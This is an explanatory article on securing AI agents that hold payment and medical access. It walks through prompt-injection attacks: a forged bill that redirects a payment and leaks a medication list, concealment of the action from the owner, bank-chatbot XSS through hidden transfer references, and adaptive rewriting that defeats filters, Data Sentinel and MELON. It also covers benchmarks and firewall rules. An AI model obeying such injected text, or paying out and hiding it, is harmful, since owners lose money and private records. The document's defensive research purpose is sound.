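# Protecting AI agents that hold credit cards, bank accounts and health records: firewalls, intrusion detection and self-diagnosis

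## How an agent with money and medical access can be hijacked

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so its output causes actions such as payments, logins and messages. People have begun to connect agents to bank accounts, payment cards and medical records because an assistant that can pay a bill is more useful than one that can only explain it. Strangers can exploit this access because an agent reads much that its owner did not write, including emails, web pages, bills and the reference lines of bank transfers, and some of the people who write that text want the money or the records. Leading US banks have found unapproved agents operating in customers' accounts and have begun to restrict them, according to Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026).

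Owners, developers and banks can protect such an agent at several points. A filter can screen what it reads, fixed rules can block some of its actions, a bank can limit its credentials, a monitor can watch for odd behaviour, and a person can stop it and repair the damage. Which of these defences helps depends on what the attacker controls, and that depends on how an agent works.

### The agent loop

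The preprint survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic system by five steps. The system receives a goal from a person, breaks it into sub-tasks, acts through tools, observes the results and updates its plan, and repeats this until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition.

In an agent, a program assembles one long text, called the context, from the developer's standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the owner's request. A language model continues that text with either an answer to the owner or a tool call, which is a structured request to another program, such as "send 98.70 to this account". The surrounding program executes the call and appends the result to the context, and the model then continues from there.

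The model produces text and ordinary software acts on it, so the model never accesses the bank directly. The two natural places for a barrier are in front of the model, where outside text comes in, and behind it, between the tool call and its execution.

Agents vary a lot in how often a person checks what they do. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a preprint review of agents in commerce, sets out four levels. At level 0 the agent only advises. At level 1 it carries out types of transaction that a person has approved beforehand, within strict limits, and people handle the exceptions. At level 2 it handles a broad range of transactions under a policy, with periodic human review, and at level 3 people set only the goals and constraints. An agent that pays the household bills sits somewhere around level 1 or 2. People use it so that they don't have to check each payment before it goes out,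 and attackers rely on the absence of that check.

### Why the model has no dependable boundary between instructions and data

The model receives a bill as text in the same context as the owner's request. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by writing text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. The name dates from 2022 and comes from SQL injection, an older attack on databases. The comparison is useful mostly for showing how the two attacks differ.

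Programs use a language called SQL to query databases. A carelessly written website builds its query by inserting a visitor's input directly into a command, such as "find the customer whose name is" followed by whatever the visitor typed. A visitor who types a quotation mark and then a command of their own can end the name early, and the database runs the rest. Parameterised queries prevent this. The website first sends the command with a gap for the input, and the database works out the command's structure before it receives the input. The input then fills the gap as a value, so the database treats it as a name even if it contains a command.

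That cure works because SQL has a formal grammar that determines exactly which characters are command and which are value. English has no such grammar. The sentence "Please pay the balance to our new account" is information when the bill is genuine and an attack when the bill is forged. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far, and nothing in that operation separates instructions from data. SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare, after a decade of breaches led to better defaults. He thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never get a fix of that kind.

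This is an experienced practitioner's judgement, not a theorem, and people have tried to prove it wrong. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine models and found that none had a dedicated mechanism for separating the two. Rewording the prompts, optimising them and further training all failed to produce a model that separated them reliably and stayed useful. *ASIDE* (2025) changed the architecture. A model represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and *ASIDE* rotates the vector of every token that arrives as data, so the same word has a different representation depending on where it came from. The rotation acts as a label that the attacker's wording cannot remove. But the model still has to learn from training examples what to do with the label, so it only tends to keep data separate from instructions, whereas a database's grammar makes that separation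 a fixed rule.

Even a perfect label marking a document as data would leave a problem for agents that pay bills. An owner who says "pay this bill" wants the agent to take the amount and the payee from the document, so the agent is only useful if data can affect what it does.

David C suggests dropping the SQL comparison and treating the model as a "confused deputy", the security term for a privileged program that is tricked into acting for someone who lacks its privileges. Engineers can usually fix a confused deputy, but he calls the language model an "inherently confusable" one. This means the designer should limit the harm that confusion can cause, and should consider not using a model where the remaining risk is too high.

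Injection can be direct or indirect. In direct injection, the attacker types to the model. In a 2024 game, players tried to persuade a chatbot called Freysa to transfer a prize pool that it had been instructed never to transfer. The Decoder's *Hacker wins $47,000 by tricking AI chatbot with smart prompting* recounts how, after 482 attempts, one player posed as an administrator and redefined the bot's transfer function as one for incoming money, after which the bot paid out.

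A private owner's agent is less exposed to this, because normally only the owner types to it. Its main risk is indirect injection, where the instructions arrive in untrusted content, meaning anything the agent reads that its owner did not write. In July 2026 the security company Zscaler, which sells defences against such attacks, described live websites that carried payment instructions for agents in a part of the page positioned off the visible screen. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that four of the 26 models in Zscaler's sandbox test made the payment. The attacker's real wallet had received some money, but no payment matched the small sum the website asked for. Criminals are therefore trying this attack, but it is unclear whether it has worked on anyone.

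### Three kinds of compromise

People say that an agent "got hacked" for at least three situations which call for different defences.

In a hijacked context, the agent's software is intact but it follows instructions planted by an outsider. Most research on prompt injection assumes this situation. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on testing defences, explicitly assumes that nobody has tampered with the model, the program that executes its tool calls or the installed defences, and that only the content returned by tools is suspect. Inspecting the agent's code would therefore reveal nothing wrong, but screening incoming text or checking each action before the agent takes it can help.

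In an altered system, the attacker has changed the agent's code, model weights, settings, tools or stored memory. Examples include a malicious add-on that drains a wallet and an injected command that an assistant saves to memory and obeys in later sessions. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* describes a ChatGPT flaw that allowed the latter. Starting a new conversation clears a hijacked context but doesn't repair an altered system. Any protection that runs inside the altered part may also have changed, so evidence about the system's condition has to come from outside it.

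An attacker who steals a password, card number or logged-in session can deal with the bank directly, without going through the agent. Filters around the agent can't detect this. Only limits enforced by the bank or card issuer, and the ability to cancel the credential, still offer protection.

One kind of hijacking often leads to another. A hijacked context can lead to stolen credentials, for instance, when an injected instruction makes the agent email out a password. Resetting the agent won't stop the attacker from using that password.

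### What is at stake, and an electricity bill

An agent with bank and medical access puts money, login secrets, and the secrecy and correctness of records at risk. Some of this harm is easier to undo than the rest. Syed and colleagues place healthcare in their highest risk tier, for irreversible harm, and the management of financial accounts one tier lower, for significant but recoverable harm. Both ratings are judgements, and the second slightly understates how hard financial harm can be to reverse. Ma and colleagues list paying a bill as an action that is often irreversible. Whether a payment can be reversed depends largely on the payment method, since a cardholder can dispute a charge but nobody can recall a settled cryptocurrency transfer.

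Disclosure of a diagnosis can't be undone. An altered record is harder to notice. If someone deletes an allergy from a patient's file, no harm follows until a doctor relies on the file, perhaps months later. Secrecy and correctness need separate protection, since read-only access keeps an agent from changing a record but doesn't stop it from passing the record on. Login secrets matter mainly because of what they give access to, and they remain valid after the conversation that leaked them has ended.

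Suppose a household's agent can pay from the family's bank account and can read, but not change, the owner's medical record. The owner asks it to pay an electricity bill for 98.70 that came by email. The bill is a forgery, or a real one that somebody has edited. It says the supplier has moved to a new bank account, gives the number, and says the payment reference must list the household's current medications so that the supplier can keep the home on its register of medically vulnerable customers.

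The agent opens the bill, and the text enters its context. Because the text includes a reason to look up the medical record, the agent does so. It then sends a single payment of 98.70 to the attacker's account, with the medication list in the reference field, and tells the owner it has paid the bill. The attacker has not altered the software and has no password, and the owner had given the agent permission to use every tool involved.

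The owner might not notice the hijacking either, because people tend to see only an agent's final message. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a large public attack competition that made concealment part of the task for this reason. In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and kept any sign of it out of its reply.

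The forged bill's request for the medication list is easier to stop than its request for payment to a false account. A rule or a reviewer could reject the first because paying for electricity doesn't require a medication list. The new account number is harder to catch because it fits the task, and the owner relied on the bill to identify the payee.

Ma and colleagues measured how much this kind of delegation matters by comparing three types of request. The first specifies everything. The second names the action but leaves details such as the amount or payee to outside text, as in a request to pay the bill in a named file. The third leaves the action itself open, as in "do all the tasks on my list". A standard injection against an undefended agent on GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, succeeded in 43.3% of cases for the first type, 63.9% for the second and 87.5% for the third. The absolute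 numbers will differ for a current model, but the ordering is more likely to last because it follows from how much of the decision the owner leaves to outside text.

### Two demonstrations on real bank assistants

Researchers have carried out attacks close to this one on assistants that banks offer inside their own apps. Both accounts come from the finders.

Blue41, a company that sells monitoring for AI agents, published the first in April 2026. Its researchers sent a tiny transfer (€0.02 in the report's text, €0.01 in a picture caption) to an account at a European bank and put a prompt injection in the description field. When the account holder asked the bank's assistant for recent transactions, the assistant fetched the list, and the description entered the model's context. The assistant then produced a phishing message disguised as a request from the bank to log in again. The message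 appeared inside the bank's own app, and such a message can cite the customer's real transactions, which an ordinary phishing email cannot do.

The bank already had guardrails against injection, but they missed this attack because the description looked like ordinary transaction data on its own and became dangerous only when the assistant used it. That finding is worth taking seriously even though Blue41 sells an alternative. However, this was a controlled demonstration. Blue41 reports no customers giving up passwords and no money being moved, and it doesn't say how many tries the attack needed. A victim would still have had to believe the message and act on it. Blue41 and the bank then checked together that the bank's changes had fixed the vulnerability.

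The second case, described in Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026), went deeper into the bank's systems. The researchers tested the new chatbot of their own business bank, which could read customer data and trigger actions. They asked it to add a payee whose name contained a fragment of web-page code. The chatbot repeated the name in its answer, and the bank's web page ran the fragment as code instead of displaying it as text. This flaw is called cross-site scripting, or XSS, and is related to SQL injection. Within two minutes of first using the chatbot, the researchers had made the page run a harmless test command. A longer fragment fetched a program from their server and ran it inside the logged-in banking session, where it requested the user's email address from the bank and sent it to an outside machine.

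So far, the researchers had attacked only themselves. To show that a stranger could do it, they hid the text in a PDF invoice, in white on a white background, and also split it across the reference lines of two one-cent transfers. European bank transfers forbid the characters that web code needs, which would normally keep such an attack out of a payment reference. The researchers wrote substitutes for those characters and added an instruction to convert them back. The model followed the instruction and restored the forbidden characters.

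Positive Security acknowledges that the program read an email address and took no money. To reach the account balance, the program would still have had to get past the bank's multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone), but the researchers found no other barrier. The video of the bank-transfer attack also shows some of the instructions repeated in the user's own prompt, because the team did not want to send many test payments through live systems. The video therefore does not prove that the payment references alone would have been enough. The bank received the report on 13 July 2026 and said on 15 July that it had fixed the problem. In a quick retest that day, the page now seemed to always display the chatbot's output as plain text.

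This attack began by hijacking the model's context, but it gave the attacker something close to stolen credentials, because the injected script could send requests to the bank from the session without the model. The fix, like the flaw, was in the web page, which now displays output as text. This is a long-established defence against XSS, similar to parameterised queries, and it works however persuasive the injection is. As far as the account shows, the model is as easy to manipulate as before, but an attacker who manipulates it can no longer use this route to run a script in the session.

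### AgentDojo and the measures of success

Demonstrations show that an attack is possible, but to compare defences, researchers need to run the same attacks on many agents. The most common testing ground is *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates four settings: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, travel booking and a bank. Each setting has ordinary user tasks and attacker's goals. In the bank, one user task is to pay the bill in a file, much as in the household example, and one attacker's goal is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. AgentDojo pairs every user task in a setting with every attacker's goal there, so the bank's 16 tasks and nine goals produce 144 test cases, out of 949 in the version that *SecOPD* (2026) used.

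The injections sit where untrusted text would naturally appear, such as the body of an email. After each run, a program checks the simulated accounts to see whether the money moved (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026, *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*). Using a second language model as the judge would be easier, but an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

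Three measures recur in this research.

- The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's action.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that a detector flags.
- AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless item, so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

An attack success rate can mislead on its own. An agent that refuses every task scores zero, so AgentDojo also records how many ordinary tasks the agent completes. *Render Before Reading* (2026) describes a milder case. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of zero under its default prompt, but some of that apparent safety came from inaction, because the model had often put off financial actions for which it lacked details.

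When attacks are rare, false alarms can far outnumber them. If one item in 10,000 is an attack and a detector flags 1% of harmless items, the owner gets about a hundred false alarms for each real attack, even if the detector catches every attack. In the original AgentDojo tests, one detector stopped the agent whenever it flagged something, and it flagged harmless text often enough to make the agent markedly less useful. AUROC averages a detector's performance over every possible alarm threshold, so a detector with a high AUROC can still miss many attacks at a threshold that keeps false alarms tolerable for the owner.

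The largest caution is that AgentDojo's standard injection is a fixed text, which a defence can learn to recognise. Ma and colleagues had another model rewrite the injections over six rounds, with only their success or failure as feedback, and attack success rose against most of the defences that had held off the fixed text. Some models also resist the fixed text without any defence. It succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in 0.3% of cases, so any defence added to that model would appear highly effective.

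Human attackers are a harder test. In a competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models of the 2025 generation, in scenarios that included finance and healthcare. They succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Unlike most real attackers, they could see the conversation in advance and knew the exact tool call they had to trigger. The organisers therefore call the results an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, not an estimate of how often attacks happen.

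A 0.5% success rate is still a concern when each attempt costs one cent, because an attacker can try many times. If attempts were independent, the attacker would have about a 50% chance of at least one success after 140 tries. Real attempts are not independent, and a bank might notice 140 unusual transfers. But successes in the competition kept growing roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas.

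## Filters that screen what the agent reads

A text filter is meant to stop a malicious payment reference at the earliest possible point, before the agent's model reads it. The filter uses a classifier or a second language model to check untrusted content for injected instructions. Filters are the easiest protection to add because developers can put one in front of almost any agent without changing the model, its tools or the bank's systems.

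Filters stop many attacks, but how many depends heavily on whether the attacker can revise a text after it fails. Many of the most impressive published figures come from tests in which the attacker couldn't do this.

### A bill on its way to the model

When the household's agent opens the forged electricity bill, the program that runs the agent sends the text to a small classifier before adding it to the model's context. Small classifiers can process only a limited length of text at a time, so the program cuts a long email or web page into pieces. The classifier scores how closely each piece resembles an injection, often from 0 to 1, and the program compares that score with a threshold set by the developer.

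Pieces with low scores go through to the agent. When a piece scores high, the program can block the whole bill or remove the suspicious passage and pass on the rest. Some designs send borderline pieces to a larger, slower model, which saves computation because most text never needs the extra check.

All of these options can fail. If the filter blocks a genuine bill, the bill goes unpaid. If it strips a passage, the agent may lose an invoice number in the same sentence. Screening items one by one also helps an attacker who splits an instruction across several of them, because no single item contains all of it. Positive Security split an instruction this way across two one-cent transfers.

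A filter might well catch the forged bill's request for the medication list, but it would probably let through the notice of a new bank account. Genuine suppliers write the same sentence when they change banks, so a filter strict enough to block the forgery would block their notices too.

### Small classifiers and second models

Developers build most small classifiers by taking BERT, an older and much smaller type of language model that is good at sorting texts into categories, and training it on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, *The Attacker Moves Second*, 2025). Meta's Prompt Guard, PIGuard and a detector from the security company Protect AI are all built this way. One version of Prompt Guard 2 has 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). That is tiny by current standards, so running it on everything the agent reads is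 quick and takes little computing power.

PromptArmor instead asks a full language model whether each tool result contains an injection. Rassul and Rashid (2026) write in *AgentShield*, a preprint that compares several defences, that this adds one model call per tool use. PromptArmor's reported false-alarm rate on English text is below 1%. A full language model should cope better with unusual phrasing than a small classifier, but it has to read the attacker's text, so the attacker can write instructions for it as well as for the agent. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, a preprint from LaunchSafe Research, citing guidance from OWASP, a software-security organisation.

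A system called Data Sentinel tries to use that weakness as a test. It prompts a screening model to repeat a secret key and ignore the suspect item that follows. If the model repeats the key, Data Sentinel treats the item as safe. Otherwise, it raises an alarm, because something in the item has probably diverted the model.

(Detectors called probes look at the internal activations of the agent's own model instead of the text, which makes them a form of self-monitoring.)

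### Marking text and ranking instructions

Developers can also leave the untrusted text in place and try to make the agent's model handle it properly. In spotlighting, the program wraps each tool result in special markers, and the standing instructions tell the model to ignore any instructions between them. A related technique, prompt sandwiching, repeats the owner's request after the untrusted text. Spotlighting adds almost no overhead, but the markers and the warning are only more text in the context, so they help only to the extent that the model follows them.

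Rassul and Rashid tested spotlighting on four models, running each model 512 times per condition. With spotlighting, the attack success rate rose from 10.0% to 13.3% on GPT-4o-mini, stayed at 7.2% on DeepSeek-V3, and fell from 1.8% to 0.2% on Llama 3.3. GPT-5-mini resisted every attack with or without spotlighting. The rise on GPT-4o-mini could be chance, so these results are better evidence that spotlighting is unreliable than that it does harm. Rassul and Rashid are also promoting a rival design, which uses decoy tools to catch hijacked agents.

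Another preprint, *ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026), found much the same with more carefully written attacks, each fitted to the document that carried it. An electricity bill, for example, might include a note telling the agent to send the same amount to a second account as a service charge. These attacks succeeded in 28.8% of cases against an undefended agent on GPT-4o-mini, and in 34.7% when delimiters surrounded the outside text. Adding an instruction to treat that text purely as data resulted in a 33.1% success rate. Sandwiching lowered the rate to 18.8%, but the agent completed 75.0% of ordinary tasks, down from 92.5%, and used 14 times as many tokens.

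Weng and colleagues think marking fails here because the injected note looks like evidence the agent needs for its task. A bill might include a service charge.

Training is a more thorough approach. Developers rank the sources of instructions in what is called an instruction hierarchy, with their own standing instructions at the top, the user's requests below them and tool results at the bottom. They then train the model on conflicts between these sources until it reliably follows the higher one. Early versions let many attacks through. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests on GPT-4o-mini in which existing attacks, without any adaptation, scored 0.68 and 0.75 for success on a scale from 0 to 1. Later models handle direct conflicts far better, but ranking instructions still doesn't protect against a false account number, because an account number isn't an instruction.

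### What rare attacks do to false alarms

The rates used earlier were one attack in 10,000 items and 1% of harmless items flagged. At those rates, a filter that detects 99% of attacks would correctly flag 99 attacks in a million items and wrongly flag about 9,999 harmless items, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real.

If an agent reads 200 items a day, its owner would get two false alarms every day and a real one about every 50 days. Many owners would have stopped checking carefully by the time a real one came. If the program blocks flagged items without asking, the owner gets no alarms but loses two genuine items a day, some of which will be bills.

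The table below applies other assumptions to the same million items. The last row uses the rates that Rassul and Rashid measured for Protect AI's detector on English text.

| Items that are attacks | Attacks detected | Harmless items flagged | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 1% | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
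| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 0.01% | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 44.6% | 2.1% | 45 | 20,998 | 0.2% |

A filter therefore suits an inbox under heavy attack better than an ordinary household's. For half the household's alarms to be real, the filter could flag only about one in 10,000 harmless items. Confirming a rate that low would take a test of roughly 30,000 harmless items with no false alarms. Rassul and Rashid used 177 harmless items across three languages, which is enough to reveal a bad detector but too few to confirm such a low false-alarm rate.

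In Rassul and Rashid's test, Protect AI's detector flagged 97.6% of the attacks in Kurdish, but it also flagged 97.5% of the harmless Kurdish texts. In Arabic it flagged 74.4% of attacks and 75.0% of harmless texts. An alarm in either language therefore gave no indication of whether the text was an attack. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 raised no false alarms in any of the three languages, but it caught only about 1% of the attacks, including those in English. Rassul and Rashid wrote the attacks themselves and used machine translation that a native speaker then reviewed. Other test texts might give somewhat different figures, but on this evidence neither detector would be useful to a family that gets its bills in Kurdish.

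### Attacks that change after they fail

PIGuard reduced the attack success rate of AgentDojo's fixed injection to 0.0% on every model that Ma and colleagues tried. They then used Gemini 3.1 Pro to rewrite the injection over six rounds, covering AgentDojo's banking, messaging and travel settings. Each time, Gemini received a ranked list of earlier attempts, diagnosed why some had worked and others had failed, and wrote one new version. It had general knowledge of the kinds of defence in use but no information about which one the agent was running.

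On GPT-4o-mini, rewriting the attacks raised their success rate from 0.0% to 28.0% against PIGuard, from 7.2% to 15.4% against Protect AI's detector, and from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter, which uses a language model to clean tool results. Gemini 2.5 Flash was more resistant, and the rewritten attacks got past both PIGuard and the agent in only 4.6% of cases.

A real attacker can get the feedback this method needs from payments. If an injection redirects money to the attacker's account, they can count the successes by watching that account, though they can't see the failures.

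The rewritten attacks succeeded most often against the most open-ended requests. With PIGuard in place, they succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the owner had specified everything and 54.2% of cases where the owner had left the action itself to outside text. If the owner asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list, the attacker can add a payment as one more entry, which need not look like an injection.

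Nasr and colleagues, a group with members from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, gave the attacker much more help. They tested twelve published defences. Ten were meant at least partly for prompt injection and two mainly for jailbreaks, where the user tries to get forbidden answers out of a model. In their attacks, a program repeatedly proposes candidate texts, scores them against the defended system and uses the best to propose better ones. Against detectors, the program also received the detector's confidence score, which showed whether a rewording had come closer to passing.

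The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defenses. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching, but the new attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, rose from 2% to 96%. Among the detectors, the rate was above 90% for Prompt Guard, Protect AI's detector and Google's Model Armor, and lowest for PIGuard, at 71%.

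The winning texts were often dull. One that passed Protect AI's detector claimed a new company policy required staff to log every calendar change by deleting a certain temporary file. It contained no demand to ignore earlier instructions, and a real office might send a similar message. A detector strict enough to flag such messages would also flag many harmless ones.

Defences that rely on secret tests also failed. Data Sentinel missed attack text that redefined the terms of the model's task instead of telling the model to abandon it, so that a model sorting reviews by sentiment would in effect be sorting messages into spam and normal. Another defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time with the owner's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If both runs produce the same tool call, MELON attributes the call to the outside text. Nasr and colleagues' search beat MELON 76% of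 the time without using any knowledge of how it worked. With that knowledge, the attack added a note telling any system that was only summarising the file to ignore the instructions, and the success rate rose to 95%.

More than 500 people also attacked these defences in an online competition. Together, they succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, compared with a 69% success rate for the automated search.

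### Why fixed tests misled

A filter that has only learned the wording of known attacks may miss new ones, because attackers have every reason to write something different. This would be a modest problem in many other uses of machine learning, where future inputs resemble past ones. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero reported attack success rates on public tests were often among the easiest to break with a new attack.

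Old attacks also become less effective over time. Rassul and Rashid tried a second benchmark, InjecAgent, and found that fewer than 1% of its attacks still worked on current models, which left their system almost nothing to detect.

Researchers had seen this before with image classifiers, where many defences looked strong until somebody designed an attack for them. Ma and colleagues recall a later study that broke thirteen such defences, even though their developers had tested them with adaptive attacks. Developers' own tests are therefore not enough, since they may not try hard enough or think of the right method. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues had already got past all eight of the agent defences they tested, with success rates consistently above 50%.

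Nasr and colleagues ignored the resources an attack would need because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, and few criminals will see a bank's detector scores, so these results don't mean that a household's agent will fall to 90% of attacks. The 28.0% from Ma and colleagues, with six rounds of rewriting and no inside knowledge, is closer to what an ordinary thief with a good language model might achieve, though it too comes from an old and weak target model.

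### What repetition does

An attacker who doesn't revise the text can still try again. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for the 2025 model from the security company Gray Swan, which also ran Dziemian and colleagues' competition. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Some rival models had rates as high as 92%. Narisetty and colleagues cite the same figures for Opus 4.5 and say the tests took place in coding environments.

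If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − 0.953ⁿ, or about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The measured rates are lower, probably because some scenarios resist almost every attack while others fail quickly, so repeated attempts at a resistant scenario achieve little. Even so, a 63% failure rate would be far too high for an agent that holds a bank login.

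How often attacks succeed also depends on the type of task. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the rate had reached 78.6% without added safeguards and 57.1% with them. A household agent that fills in forms on a bank's website works much more like the model in the graphical interface test.

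### Developers' results in mid-2026

These rates have since fallen considerably. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces the results for Claude Opus 5, released in July. On a newer Gray Swan benchmark, attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in a separate test of browser agents, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios.

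OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) also reports a large improvement. In OpenAI's internal tests, the share of indirect attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for Astra. OpenAI had trained Astra against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that generates new attacks during training. This approach fits a lesson that Nasr and colleagues drew from image classifiers, which gained some lasting protection from training against freshly optimised attacks but little from training against a fixed collection. But OpenAI also uses GPT-Red in its internal tests, so the 0.21% may partly reflect Astra's training against the same attacker.

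Astra did worse in an outside test by Gray Swan, which covered coding, computer use and other tool use. The attackers' aims included unauthorised payments. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against a version of Astra with its safeguards on. This figure is not directly comparable with the 2.0% for Opus 5 because the two developers used different collections of attacks.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts, attacks in Anthropic's report | Success within 15 attempts, attacks in OpenAI's report |
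|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | not reported | 8.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's rate differs by seven points between the two columns. OpenAI's collection has 1,810 attacks and Anthropic's has 1,130, according to a summary by TechFeed. The order of models can also change with the test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives attack success rates of 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, two less capable versions of GPT-5.6, in OpenAI's own indirect test. Both were slightly more robust than Sol in that test, but less robust than Sol on the benchmark in Anthropic's report.

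According to TechRepublic's figures, ranking instructions works best against direct attacks, which succeeded against Sol about 0.05% of the time. Indirect attacks, the main risk to a private owner's agent, succeeded 3.77% of the time.

The improvement is credible because two companies report it and an outside firm's attacks support it, but the evidence is too weak to rely on it to protect a bank account. Gray Swan's attackers wrote the attacks used to test Astra in early 2026, well before the model's release, so this is another fixed test, though a much harder one than AgentDojo's. Zero failures in 129 browser scenarios is statistically compatible with a true failure rate of about 2% across scenarios of that kind. At a 0.21% success rate, an attacker who can send hundreds of one-cent transfers could still succeed. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

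### What filters still contribute

A filter that misses some attacks is still worth having, just as an imperfect spam filter is. Many of the attacks an agent meets will be crude text that a criminal has copied onto many pages without testing it against anyone's defences. Nasr and colleagues broke every detector they tried, but they still call detectors a "useful—but limited" part of a broader defence because they are easy to install and block unsophisticated attacks.

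Filters reduced successful attacks even when the attacker adapted. Ma and colleagues' rewritten attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time against GPT-4o-mini with no defence, 28.0% with PIGuard and 15.4% with Protect AI's filter. However, both filters also cut the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed by a quarter to a half, because they removed harmless content along with the injections. Weng and colleagues found a similar trade-off with a classifier called InjecGuard, which lowered attack success from 28.8% to 12.8% but blocked at least one action in 20% of the runs that contained no attack.

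Safeguards on newer models seem to help most against attackers who try only once. VentureBeat reported that added safeguards cut the success rate of single attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 in coding from 7.03% to 2.09%, a reduction of about 70%. In the graphical-interface test of Opus 4.6, they reduced success over 200 attempts by only about 27%. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ, but it is consistent with persistent attackers eventually finding the gaps.

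Narisetty and colleagues point out that a filter of this kind reduces incidents but doesn't guarantee a limit on them. An owner who loses an occasional small payment may care mainly about the average loss, which a filter lowers, but one whose savings could disappear in a single transfer also needs protection that holds in the worst case.

Adding a second filter is a poor way to achieve this. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss only 1% if their errors were independent, but an attacker can keep revising one text until it passes both. Nasr and colleagues' attacks got past combinations of detectors as well as single ones. It is more useful to pair a filter with a check that doesn't depend on wording. For example, if the bank refuses transfers to any account the owner hasn't approved, it will block a transfer to the new account number on the forged bill, however natural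 the bill's wording is.

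## Rule-based firewalls between the agent and its tools

An action firewall is a program outside the model that allows or refuses each tool call by fixed rules. It checks each call after the model requests it and before the call runs, so it doesn't need to detect suspicious wording in a bill.

In tests so far, firewalls have resisted attackers who revise their attacks better than text filters have, but there is less evidence for firewalls. One of the strictest designs also failed to complete about half of ordinary banking tasks. Many of these failures come from requests like "pay this bill", where the agent has to get the payee from outside text because the user hasn't named one.

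### The reference monitor and the integrity rule

In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, James Anderson called such a program a reference monitor and set three requirements for it. Every attempt to use a protected resource must pass through it, the programs it controls must be unable to alter it, and it must be small enough to verify. Narisetty and colleagues use these requirements as a checklist for agent defences.

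A firewall on the payment tool achieves little if the household's agent can also pay through the bank's website. It also achieves little if the agent can edit the file containing its rules, because an injected instruction can make the agent change them first. A second language model that approves payments fails the last requirement, since nobody can verify how it will respond to every text an attacker might write.

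The monitor also needs a rule to enforce. Narisetty and colleagues take one from Kenneth Biba's 1977 work on integrity, which here means protection from improper changes. In a simple version, everything the agent reads has a trust level T, which is 1 for the owner's request and the developer's instructions and 0 for anything a stranger could have written. Each action *a* has a required level R(*a*).

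1. When the agent reads an item *d*, its own level drops to the item's level if that is lower: T(agent) ← min(T(agent), T(*d*)).
2. The agent may carry out *a* only if T(agent) ≥ R(*a*), or if a trusted source endorses *a*.

The household's agent is at level 1 after the owner's request and drops to level 0 when it opens the bill. A payment requires level 1, so the monitor blocks it unless the owner or another trusted source endorses that payment. The rule depends only on where the text came from, so an attacker can't get around it with better wording. For the same reason, paying a genuine bill also requires an endorsement.

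### A rule set for the household's agent

A developer can approximate the integrity rule with conditions on particular tools. A short rule set for paying household bills might look like this:

| Tool call | When the firewall allows it |
|---|---|
| Read an email or attachment | Always |
| Send a payment | The account is on the owner's saved-payee list, the amount is at most 150, and the reference is the customer number saved with that payee |
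| Read the medical record | Never while paying a bill |
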